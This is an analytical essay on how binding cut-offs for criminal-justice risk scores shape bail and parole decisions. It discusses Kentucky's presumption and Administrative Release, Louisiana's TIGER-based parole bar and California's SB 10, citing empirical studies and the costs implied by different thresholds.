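Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models produces. In the test, this policy wrongly flagged 28 percent of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43 percent for single models built for accuracy alone. But it missed 31 percent of the people who did reoffend, compared with 17 percent for the single models. Models can also agree on a wrong prediction. The 78 models agreed as often as they did because their mistakes largely overlapped, and models of this kind were wrong about roughly a third of people overall.

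The PSA also has an arbitrary age cut-off. Faddoul and colleagues point out that defendants lose two points on its new-arrest scale when they turn 23, which is usually enough to lower the final score by one level. If a mandate began at that level, turning 23 could determine whether a defendant went to jail.

### The Handoff Tree

Faddoul and colleagues designed the Handoff Tree to apply cut-offs to error rates instead of scores. It is a decision tree, a model that sorts people using a series of questions, such as whether a defendant is over 33 and how many court dates they have missed. The questions divide past defendants, all of whom judges had released, into clusters of similar people. The algorithm then matches each new defendant to a cluster. If nearly everyone in that cluster came to court, the algorithm predicts "very low risk". If the outcomes were mixed, it makes no prediction and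 the judge decides.

The designer sets the largest share of false positives allowed in a high-risk cluster and the largest share of failures allowed in a very-low-risk one. In Faddoul and colleagues' toy example, 13 percent of one very-low-risk cluster missed court. Of the people in the high-risk cluster, who had all missed at least four dates, 60 percent came to court. A defendant under 33 with one missed date goes to the judge. The decision tree gives predictions with error rates but doesn't recommend actions, so an agency would have to add the actions to make any band binding.

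For a calibrated score, a limit on the error rate can produce the same bands as two cut-offs. If people have a 22 percent risk of failing, predicting that they will not fail is wrong 22 percent of the time. Sending the judge every case with a higher error rate therefore means the judge decides cases with risks between 22 and 78 percent. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, describe the same relationship for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1 and peaks at a probability of 50 percent. An entropy limit of about 0.76 gives the same cut-offs.

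If an agency draws its bands by rank or by raw score, a points system always has a top score to label high risk, but a tree may have no cluster that meets the limit for high risk, in which case nobody gets the label. A tree can also capture combinations that a points system misses, for example if an old missed court date means something different for a 20-year-old than for a 50-year-old. However, more questions produce smaller clusters, whose rates are less certain. If 2 people in a cluster of 20 missed court, the recorded rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 percent. Faddoul and colleagues suggest averaging many trees to soften the borders between clusters, although that makes it harder to trace why a person got a particular prediction.

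Their toy example also shows how much the choice of limits matters. A cluster with 60 percent false positives has a 40 percent risk, which is close to the point of greatest uncertainty. Given the invented judge described above, automatically detaining everyone in that cluster would make sense only if a failure were almost six times as bad as a needless detention.

A more basic weakness of the Handoff Tree is that it sends a case to the judge when the algorithm is unreliable, without checking whether the judge would do better. Sargeant and colleagues argue that it is often unwarranted to assume the judge would, since nobody can know in advance who will reoffend. They also warn that predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little data, whose members would then face longer waits and less consistent decisions. An agency should therefore estimate H for the cases it plans to hand over,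 and for each large group among them.

### Revising a cut-off safely

A fixed cut-off limits what an agency can learn from its own records. Under the PSA, everyone with at least 4 points on the violence scale gets the violence flag and nobody with fewer does, so the records do not show what would happen if people with 5 points had no flag. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, developed a way to revise such a cut-off while limiting the risk of a worse result:

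1. For people whom the old and new cut-offs treat alike, use the recorded outcomes.
2. For everyone else, work out the range of outcomes that fits both the data and a stated assumption. For the violence flag, the assumption was that its effect cannot change by more than a set amount from one point total to the next.
3. For each possible cut-off, take the worst result in that range, and choose the cut-off whose worst result is best.

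Because the old cut-off is one of the candidates and its results are known, the procedure keeps it unless another cut-off would do at least as well even in the worst case. This protection fails if the assumption is wrong. Even if the assumption is right, the protection is not certain, and the calculations for the flag used a confidence level of 80 percent.

The data came from the randomised trial in Dane County, where the judge saw the PSA in 948 of 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues could thus compare violent arrests with and without the PSA at each point total. They varied how heavily they weighted a violent arrest relative to a flag. If a violent arrest counted up to 7 times as much as a flag, the cut-off could safely rise from 4 points to 6, which would remove 95 percent of the flags. This was true even when they let the flag's effect change ten times as fast between point totals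 as the data suggested. At higher weights, the safe cut-off depended more on how fast they let the effect change. Under one intermediate assumption, it returned to 4 points once a violent arrest counted 13 times as much as a flag.

The cut-off could rise because the flags seemed to achieve little. Showing the judge the PSA had no meaningful effect on violent arrests, except among people with 6 points. For people with more than 4 points, the judge set cash bail over 30 percentage points more often after seeing the PSA, but there was no matching fall in violent arrests among those with 5 points.

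The return to 4 points at high costs is weaker evidence, because it means that the data could not rule out a worse result from a change. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for changing a rule does not show that the rule is good. They also had too little data to revise the other two PSA scores or the bail recommendations. Those scores have six levels each, and some recommendations follow from only one combination of scores. The matrix recommended cash bail for someone with a new-arrest score of 3 in just three cases. An agency that expects to revise its policy should therefore prefer a few wide bands to many narrow ones.

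The result does not carry over directly to a mandate. It comes from one judge, who was free to ignore the flag, and it counts the burden of the flag but not the burden of time in jail. When Ben-Michael and colleagues included the burden of the judge's decisions, the results became too uncertain to support a change.

Agencies can learn more if they already use different cut-offs. If one county releases people at a score where another detains them, the first county's records give some evidence of what would happen if the second released them too. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2022) used this kind of variation to redraw eligibility cut-offs with the aim of raising college enrolment. The estimated gains were small, but they remained when the total number of eligible people was held fixed. Counties that use the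 PSA with different local rules could try something similar.

### How likely failure should be before detention

A legislature can also state a probability directly. Slobogin argues that a court should normally detain someone only if a well-validated tool places them at high risk, and that only extremely persuasive evidence, such as a man's threat to kill his wife if released, should overcome the tool's result.

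Slobogin bases his threshold on the standard for an arrest. Police need probable cause, which judges in one survey put at about 45 percent certainty on average. He reasons that if the state needs that much certainty to arrest a person, it should need a risk close to 40 to 50 percent to hold them for a long time afterwards. In another survey, members of the public wanted a 60 percent chance of reoffending before they would allow detention. Slobogin accepts that some people below the threshold will fail, but argues that a lower one would detain far more people needlessly, and that reminders and help with transport can prevent some of the failures.

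Any such threshold implies a view about how bad a needless detention is compared with a failure. If t is the break-even risk, a needless detention is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a failure. The table applies this formula to several benchmarks from Slobogin and *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*.

| Benchmark | Probability | How bad a needless detention is, compared with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause, in a survey of judges | 45% | 0.8 times as bad |
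| More likely than not | 50% | Equally bad |
| Public survey on detention | 60% | 1.5 times as bad |
| Clear and convincing evidence, in a survey of judges | 75% | 3 times as bad |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 19 times as bad |

Under Slobogin's range, a needless detention is at least two-thirds as bad as a failure and at most equally bad. Some scholars think this range is too low. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Stevenson and Mayson weighed the costs and benefits of detention and concluded that the threshold should be well above 50 percent.

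The comparison with arrest is also loose. Probable cause describes how sure the police must be that someone has already committed a crime, while a risk score estimates what a person might do later. A judge can be certain that a defendant belongs to a group with a 20 percent risk, but standards of proof do not settle whether that risk is high enough.

Slobogin's proposal that courts follow the PSA's high-risk label also conflicts in practice with his own threshold. In New Mexico only 29 percent of people with the top score would have failed, and the Kentucky rates were similar, so his threshold would forbid automatic detention in both states. In New Jersey a score of 6 would meet the threshold if any new charge counts, but the violence flag, at about 17 percent, would not. Anyone setting a threshold therefore needs to specify which outcome it applies to.

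Other critics object to basing detention on a score at all, partly because they think biased policing inflates the scores of Black defendants. Slobogin replies that the PSA counts past convictions, not past arrests. He also cites a study of Cook County, Illinois, in which PSA scores and legal factors accounted for the gap in detention between Black and white defendants. This is only a partial answer, because policing also affects who gets convicted. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* describes a hypothetical case in which two groups offend at the same rate but police watch one more closely, so its innocent members build up longer records. The same flag is right 64 percent of the time in one group and 11 percent in the other. A single cut-off on the score would then correspond to very different probabilities in the two groups.

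Critics also say that a score ignores the individual's circumstances. Slobogin answers that judges can read the same hardship as a reason for mercy or as a sign of danger, and that defendants find a judge's unstated reasons harder to challenge than a list of nine factors. Critics further object that people cannot change their age or their past convictions, and he replies that the purpose of pretrial detention is to prevent harm, not to assign blame. These answers support using scores more than they support requiring judges to follow them, since a judge could use a score and still hear the defendant's story.

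A stated probability works better as a minimum for allowing detention than as the point at which detention becomes automatic. If wrongly detaining someone is as bad as wrongly releasing them, the break-even risk is 50 percent, but in the worked example automatic detention starts only at 78 percent. Between those two levels, detaining everyone would be better than releasing everyone, but letting the judge choose would be better than either.

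### Who chooses the costs

Data can supply r and sometimes H, but not R or D. Ben-Michael and colleagues decline to choose a cost ratio and say that the choice may require policymakers to work with the affected communities. They cite a survey by Stevenson and Mayson in which half the respondents rated being the victim of an assault as equal to between five days and six months in jail. By those answers, an assault would be between one-sixth and six times as bad as a month's detention, a 36-fold range that leaves out the other half of the respondents.

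Local officials already make this choice, usually without stating it, when they decide which action each PSA score leads to. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) notes that these decisions usually reflect local policy goals and values, legal requirements and available resources. A cut-off may therefore depend partly on how many people the county can supervise.

Anyone can work out from a cut-off how much worse a new offence must be than needless confinement to justify it. Detaining everyone at Kentucky's 26 percent rate of new arrests would be better for a county than releasing them all only if a new arrest, however minor, were nearly three times as bad as a needless detention. At the 17 percent rate for New Jersey's violence flag, a violent charge would have to be almost five times as bad. Louisiana's rule against parole for anyone above low risk likewise makes sense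 only if a new crime is much worse than needless time in prison.

R should also differ between outcomes. Someone may miss a court date because they fled the country or because they had no bus fare, and Faddoul and colleagues point out that the PSA does not distinguish between the two. A legislature could set a separate R for flight, other missed court dates, new arrests, and new arrests for violent offences, and leave technical staff to calculate the cut-offs.

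Legislators are unlikely to agree on exact values, but they may agree on a range. Rambachan tested his New York simulation under many weightings, and a county can do the same before it adopts a rule. Suppose, using the invented judge again, that everyone accepts that a failure is between one and three times as bad as a needless detention. Whichever value in that range they choose, automatic release is correct for risks below 8 percent, and automatic detention is correct for risks above 78 percent. For risks in between, the case for a binding rule depends on a value the legislators still dispute.

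## Rules for low scores: presumed and automatic release

Between 2011 and 2017, Kentucky tried two rules for releasing people with low scores. The first, a presumption, required judges to release most defendants without money bail or give a reason for not doing so. Under the second, staff released eligible people without asking a judge. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, has studied both rules, offering a rare comparison of a weaker and a stronger rule in the same state.

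### The 2011 presumption

Kentucky judges decide bail by phone. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a pretrial officer reads the charges and the police account to a judge, who decides in a few minutes without the defendant or a prosecutor present. The judge can choose release on recognizance, which carries no financial penalty, or unsecured bail, which the defendant owes only after missing court or being arrested again. The harshest of the usual options is money bail, or cash bail. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested on drug and gun charges in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

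From March 2011 to June 2013, the officer also calculated a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points. A missed court date, a misdemeanor conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a verified local address each added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Someone with a pending case, a misdemeanor conviction and a missed court date had a moderate score of 11. A history of drug abuse and no verified local address would raise it to 15, a high score. Judges heard only the risk level.

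Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade in which the state's jails and prisons had filled up. It recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for the high band. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). Albright calls the rule a recommendation, but the required reason formally made it a presumption, though one judges could rebut with almost no effort.

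The binding band also covered about 90 percent of cases, those scored low or moderate risk. Judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 percent of cases, so full compliance would have changed the decision in more than half of all cases. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14.

### Measuring the effect of the recommendation

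Judges could already hear the risk level before the law took effect, and the formula used to calculate it did not change. Albright could therefore use about 131,000 cases to separate the effect of a recommended action from the effect of a prediction.

The first design, difference-in-differences, compares how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants, or about half their starting rate of 31 percent. The rise was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13.

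The second design, differences in discontinuities, compares only people close to the cut-off. Those with 13 and 14 points have nearly the same risk, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. After the law, release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation explains only part of that gap, because people just below the cut-off were also labelled "moderate" instead of "high" and fewer of them had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points. Among people with 14 points, judges released 16 percent without money bail, so the recommendation raised such releases by about 40 percent at the cut-off.

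The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a label they had not heard before. Albright estimated how often this happened by looking at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent lowers the effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent in lenient decisions for marginal cases. This replaces the 50 percent reported in earlier versions of the study.

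The weakness of this evidence is that fewer than three months of cases came from before the law took effect in June 2011, so the old gaps are imprecise. A more reassuring result is that release without money bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent, among people arrested for a misdemeanor who had no risk points at all. These people were obviously low risk, so the label gave judges no new information about them.

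### Blame as an explanation

If a recommendation only passed on information, judges who already knew the risk level should not have reacted to it. Albright's explanation is that it made mistakes cheaper for the judge. In a simplified version of the model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of failure × blame for the failure > chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20 percent chance of failing, in which case the judge would receive 10 units of blame. Money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge considers as bad as 2 units of blame. The expected blame is 2 and the expected harm from jailing is 1, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature's recommendation cuts the blame to 4, the expected blame falls to 0.8 and the judge does not set money bail, even though the defendant's risk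 is the same. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

The results fit this account but do not prove it, because nobody measured blame. Judges may also have felt obliged to follow a statute, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. The results do rule out the possibility that the recommendation worked only by telling judges how risky people were.

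### Who benefited, and for how long

Judges departed from the presumption more often for Black defendants. Albright (2024), a draft of the same paper, estimated that the law raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had similar rates of release without money bail at low and moderate risk. Afterwards, white defendants in those bands were about 10 points more likely to avoid money bail, even though everyone in them had the same recommendation. The 2025 version omits this analysis.

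Most of the difference arose between judges. When the analysis allowed the law's effect to vary by judge, the racial gap in that effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the law. The reason is unclear. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places, but the pattern also weakened once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural.

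Another calculation in the draft is more useful for choosing between a presumption and a mandate. If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so by this estimate judges' discretion accounted for nearly two-thirds of it.

The law's effect also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Its source is the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, whose article *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* covers more than a million Kentucky cases and concludes that judges "returned to their previous habits". Albright's data end in June 2013, so the estimate of 30 to 40 percent covers only the first two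 years.

The effect on time in jail was small even at the start. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had always followed the presumption, it would have risen by 37 points. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the law. The rise in release was much smaller than the change in bail decisions, probably because many of the defendants whom judges spared money bail would have paid it and been released anyway. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also increased.

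Some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others to almost none. The median judge did so for 37 percent, overruling the presumption about two-thirds of the time. Stevenson and Doleac, who found a similar spread in the use of Virginia's advisory sentencing tool, suggest elections as an explanation. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but seldom notice a needless detention, and Kentucky elects its judges. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, jail populations fell steeply after a reform that included risk scores. The reform also changed much else, so the comparison is only suggestive.

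### Administrative Release

A few Kentucky counties began testing Administrative Release in September 2013, and the state's Supreme Court made it mandatory everywhere in January 2017. Eligible people went home on recognizance without a judge hearing about them. Under the January 2017 rules, a case had to meet three conditions:

- The arrest was an ordinary one, not, for example, an arrest on a bench warrant or for breaking release conditions.
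- Every charge was on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance.
- The person's two PSA scores, which had replaced the 12 questions, added up to less than 8 out of a possible 12.

Jonathan Mercedes had two scores of 4 in his New Jersey shooting case. They add up to 8, which would send a defendant to a judge whatever the charge. Overall, the charge condition ruled out more cases than the risk condition. About three-quarters of cases met the risk condition, about a third met the charge condition, and about 21 percent met all three conditions. Hassan Travis, who had the lowest possible scores but was charged with robbery, would have gone before a judge.

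The programme still left some cases to a judge. If a judge had already written a bail amount on an arrest warrant, staff could not release the person. From December 2016, a pretrial officer could also send someone to a judge if a senior official approved. Administrative Release was therefore closer to a default than to a mandate, but the judge could no longer override it.

*No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) compares eligible with ineligible people in the same county, before and after the county joined. The study covers 136,917 cases in 99 counties and follows each county for about a year after it joined. It excludes 21 early-adopting counties, most of which had used different eligibility rules.

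| Outcome for eligible people | Before the programme | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 |
| Money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 |
| Release within one day | 76.6% | +13.7 |
| Missed court date | 10.7% | +3.3 |
| New arrest before the case ended | 8.4% | +0.7 (not statistically significant) |

Total time in jail fell by about 42 percent. Judges did not become harsher towards ineligible people to compensate, and there was no sign that arrests rose or that police changed charges to keep people out of the programme.

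The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in new arrests runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.7 points, which would be a fifth of the original rate. The study therefore rules out a large increase, but it doesn't show that there was no increase.

Albright also compared counties with different past practices to find out which part of the programme mattered. In some counties, the usual alternative to release on recognizance had been money bail, and in others it had been unsecured bail. Among people who no longer had to pay money bail, the change led to release within a day for 47 percent who would otherwise have stayed longer, although the typical amount was only a few hundred dollars. It also caused about 12 percent to miss court and about 4.6 percent to be rearrested, though the rearrest figure is only weakly significant. Replacing unsecured bail had no detectable effect on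 missed court dates or rearrests. A county that already relies on unsecured bail should therefore expect automatic release to save some hours in jail and otherwise change little.

Each additional missed court date came with 26 fewer days in jail, totalled across everyone eligible. On that measure, the programme was worthwhile if a missed court date in a minor case is less bad than 26 days of detention. Each additional new arrest came with 118 fewer days in jail at the central estimate, but only about 50 at the top of the confidence interval. When missed dates and new arrests are counted together, the reduction is 21 days per failure. Albright estimates that the programme saved about $330,000 a year in jail costs and added about $216,000 in hearing costs, without counting the costs of new arrests.

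### Moving the decision away from the judge

| | Presumption of 2011 | Administrative Release |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases covered | About 90% | About 21% |
| Who could depart from the rule | Any judge who gave a reason | From late 2016, a pretrial officer with a senior official's approval |
| Covered cases with money bail before (for 2011, including the few denied bail) | 69% | 33% |
| Fall in that rate | About 15 points | About 21 points |
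| Fall as a share of the earlier rate | About 22% | About 63% |
| Black–white gap in money bail among those covered | Grew from almost nothing to about 10 points | Shrank from 10 points to 2 |

The two rules covered different people at different times, so the table does not cleanly compare their strength. Many people eligible for Administrative Release faced charges so minor that judges would probably have been lenient under any rule. Yet before the programme, judges had released only a fifth of them on recognizance. Automatic release removed nearly two-thirds of the money bail in its band, while the presumption had removed less than a quarter.

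The racial gap also moved in the opposite direction, as expected if it came mainly from departures. An automatic rule can still produce a gap through its eligibility conditions. About 19 percent of cases with Black defendants qualified, compared with about 21.5 percent of cases with white defendants. The programme had little effect on the gap across the whole caseload because four out of five cases were outside it.

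Automatic release also lost the benefit of judges' knowledge. The people whom judges had chosen to release on recognizance before the programme missed court 10.5 percent of the time. Albright estimates that those released only because of the programme missed court 19.7 percent of the time. Judges had been picking out the people more likely to appear from a group that the rule treated alike. But they were also far too cautious, at least if the aim was to get people to court. For about 93 percent of the people the programme spared from money or unsecured bail, bail would have made no difference to whether they appeared.

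If an agency tries a weak rule first and then makes it binding, the failure rate for the same band will probably rise, because officials under a weak rule tend to release the people they consider safest. Albright makes a related point about an earlier reform that left the decision to officials. That reform raised release on recognizance by only 11 points and had little effect on misconduct, so it is weak evidence of how a rule that raises release by 50 points would affect misconduct.

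It is still uncertain whether the effect of automatic release lasts longer than that of a presumption. The effect of automatic release grew over the first year, apparently because counties became better at running it, while the effect of the 2011 law faded as judges resumed their habits. But that fading took several years, and Albright followed each county for only one year. The organisers behind Illinois's 2023 law ending money bail nevertheless concluded that discretion had weakened earlier reforms like Kentucky's, so they pressed for firm rules.

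Legislatures also have to weigh a rule's strength against the share of cases it covers. A 21-point fall in the use of money bail in 21 percent of cases removes it from about 4 percent of the whole caseload. The weak presumption changed the decision in about 13 percent of cases at first and perhaps 6 percent by 2016. If a legislature can agree on automatic release only for shoplifters and uninsured drivers, it may therefore do more by adding a presumption for the moderate scores above them, provided that departing from the presumption takes more than saying "flight risk" over the phone.

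## What a very high score should trigger: refusal, or review and help

Kentucky's rules specified what to do for people with low scores. When someone's score is very high, a policy can either refuse the person something, such as parole or release from jail, or require staff to act, for example by examining a patient or offering treatment. Louisiana has used the same risk score for both purposes.

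### A score built to assign prison programmes

Louisiana's TIGER tool (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, as part of an effort to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create TIGER, told the news organisation ProPublica that its purpose was to "treat criminal thinking". Prisons would identify the people most likely to reoffend and give them the most counselling, therapy and job training.

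The researchers used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that TIGER is at least 80 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent for the 13-question tool it replaced. The old tool rated most prisoners as medium risk, while TIGER rated most of them towards the low end. But to set a cut-off, legislators need to know how many people with a moderate rating go on to reoffend, and they cannot work that out from an accuracy rate, which combines false positives and false negatives.

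From 2018, the score also informed parole decisions and helped parole officers decide whom to supervise closely. One corrections official told LSU that too much supervision can make low-risk people more likely to return to prison, because it takes them away from their jobs.

### From a voting rule to a bar

The score already had some legal force before 2024. A prisoner with a low-risk rating who met several other conditions could get parole with two votes from a three-member panel. Anyone else needed all three. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which became Act 11, made a low-risk rating a condition of any parole.

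| Prisoner's rating | Votes needed before August 2024 | Votes needed since |
|---|---|---|
| Low, with the other conditions met | Two of three | Three of three |
| Moderate or high | Three of three | Parole not possible |

The new rule bars everyone rated above low risk from parole, so it applies to many people whose scores are not extreme. When ProPublica investigated the law in 2025, about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some were already ineligible for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out parole for large parts of its prison population.

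A prisoner with a low rating, by contrast, gets only a hearing. In July 2025, Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for armed robbery, went before a three-member panel. One member voted no, which was enough to keep him in prison.

### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Calvin Alexander, 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

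Most of the factors TIGER uses are fixed, such as the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest and past parole revocations. None of them reflects what the person has done in prison to change. Past violations weigh heavily in the score, and Alexander had once broken his parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. He told ProPublica that he could do nothing to lower his score, and compared it to "walking into a brick wall".

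Act 11 also requires a prisoner to have had no major disciplinary offence in the past 36 months, up from 12, and to complete 100 hours of pre-release programmes where the prison offers them. But a prisoner who meets both requirements still cannot get parole with a moderate risk rating.

Alonzo Allen had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record when he went before the board in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether the tool might be wrong. The panel voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

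Allen's success shows the kind of private information that the old rule let the board use. It does not prove that his score was wrong, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board until 2024, said he cared more about what prisoners had accomplished than about a moderate rating. Some of his colleagues were already refusing everyone above low risk.

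### The fall in paroles

Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores, or about 16 a month. For comparison, it decided about 33 parole cases a month in 2025. The number of cancellations understates the effect because it leaves out people who would have applied later and never got a hearing date.

Governor Jeff Landry, who campaigned on restricting parole, took office in January 2024. ProPublica later compared his first two years with the two years before.

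| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 | −60% |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 | −78% |
| Paroles per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 | −46% |

If the board had kept approving 48 percent of applicants, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles. The fall in hearings alone would have cut paroles by 60 percent, and the lower approval rate cut the remainder by almost half.

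The score bar probably did not cause the fall in the approval rate. It should have raised the rate, because it left the board with only the applicants who had the lowest TIGER risk scores. The unanimous-vote requirement and the change in the board's membership are better explanations. Landry has appointed five of the seven members, and two of those five vote for parole in only about 21 percent of cases.

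The score was also only one reason for the fall in hearings. The three-year disciplinary rule excluded some people, and the new members did not begin hearing cases until March 20, 2024, according to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). A 2017 reform had already released many people with easier cases. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that the share of prisoners convicted of violent offences rose from about 43 percent in 2012 to more than 55 percent in 2025. Approvals recovered slightly, from 71 of 343 cases in 2024 to 114 of 391 in 2025. These figures do not isolate the effect of the score.

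### Efficiency and public safety

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, said it would make the parole system more efficient. He argued that unrealistic applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved early release. Reducing the burden of review is a legitimate reason to widen a binding band, but the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023.

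Even with a backlog, the board could have heard low-risk applicants first without barring the rest. Act 11 instead requires the board to schedule hearings, as far as possible, in the order people apply.

A hearing is also cheap compared with prison. Louisiana spends about $37,000 a year on each person in a state prison and about $2,200 on each person under parole supervision. If a hearing has a one-in-four chance of releasing someone a year early, it saves about $8,700 on average after parole supervision costs. The real saving is smaller because the state still pays the same guards when one bed is empty, and the costs of new crimes would offset some of it. But the cost of hearings alone is a weak reason to abolish them for thousands of people.

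Landry's other argument is that early release is unsafe because it returns unreformed and violent criminals to the community. However, 22.2 percent of people released on parole reoffended or returned to custody within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those released at the end of their sentences. These figures suggest that the parole board's choices, supervision or both were working before the law replaced much of the board's judgement with a score. They do not prove that parole makes people safer, because the board chose whom to release and presumably chose well.

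The bar also delays more releases than it prevents. Many prisoners with moderate or high ratings will leave under mandatory "good time" rules, which shorten sentences for good behaviour without a decision by the board. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole recently began to review these prisoners' risks and needs to set suitable conditions for their supervision, but this review comes after a high score has already led to a refusal.

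### The claim of retroactive punishment

The US Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which include laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that Louisiana's rule appears to do this. The chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, and the new rule removes it because of a score that the prisoner cannot lower.

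A separate Louisiana law ended parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed on or after August 1, 2024 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest, Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024). Almost everyone the score bar affects therefore committed their crime before the bar existed, and was sentenced when a moderate rating did not rule out parole.

Texas faced a similar challenge after it began requiring two-thirds of the whole parole board to approve the release of certain prisoners. When Richard Kyles, one of those prisoners, committed his crime, the law required only a majority of a smaller panel to approve release. The federal appeals court that covers both Texas and Louisiana held that applying the new rule to him might be unconstitutional, according to Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*.

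A legal challenge might fail. The US Supreme Court asks whether a change in parole rules creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment, and a state can argue that parole was never guaranteed. Under Act 11, nobody acquires a right to parole before leaving custody. Still, Louisiana's score rule is easier to challenge than a stricter voting rule, because it removes any chance of ordinary parole. A prisoner with a moderate rating can ask for a shorter sentence instead, but that requires four votes from the pardon board and the governor's approval.

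### Louisiana in 2026

The low-risk condition is still in force under the current text of the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*. *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a summary by Parole Project, which helps people leaving prison, found no broad change of direction in the 2026 legislative session.

The state has made one exception, for prisoners who face deportation. They can go before a separate panel without a low score if they have no conviction for a sex offence or for a violent crime that carries more than ten years. The board's executive director told ProPublica that parole for deportation is "fundamentally different" from parole for people who have shown they are ready for supervision in the community.

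James Austin, a corrections expert, expects the prison population to grow from about 28,000 to about 55,800 in six years. The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, also predicts that it will double by 2034, and estimates that new prisons would cost $2 billion (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*). These forecasts cover several changes, including the end of parole for new offences. The population grew by only about 1,700 in Landry's first two years, and it is too early to say how much of any increase will come from the score bar.

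### California's Senate Bill 10

California came close to adopting a different kind of refusal. Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) in August 2018. It would have abolished cash bail and used risk scores to decide who could go home before arraignment, the first court appearance. Most people arrested for misdemeanors would have gone home without a score. For most others, pretrial staff would have calculated one and acted on it:

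- **Low risk:** staff release the person without a judge's involvement.
- **Medium risk:** staff release or hold the person under rules set by the local court.
- **High risk:** staff hold the person until arraignment.

The law barred staff from releasing some people whatever their score, including those arrested for certain violent offences. At arraignment, a judge would take over and could release a high-risk person. To keep someone in jail until trial, prosecutors would have to ask for a detention hearing. At that hearing, a high score would still create a presumption of detention if combined with certain other facts, such as a recent conviction for a serious felony.

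SB 10 was thus binding at both ends, but its high band determined only the first few days. Louisiana's bar can determine years.

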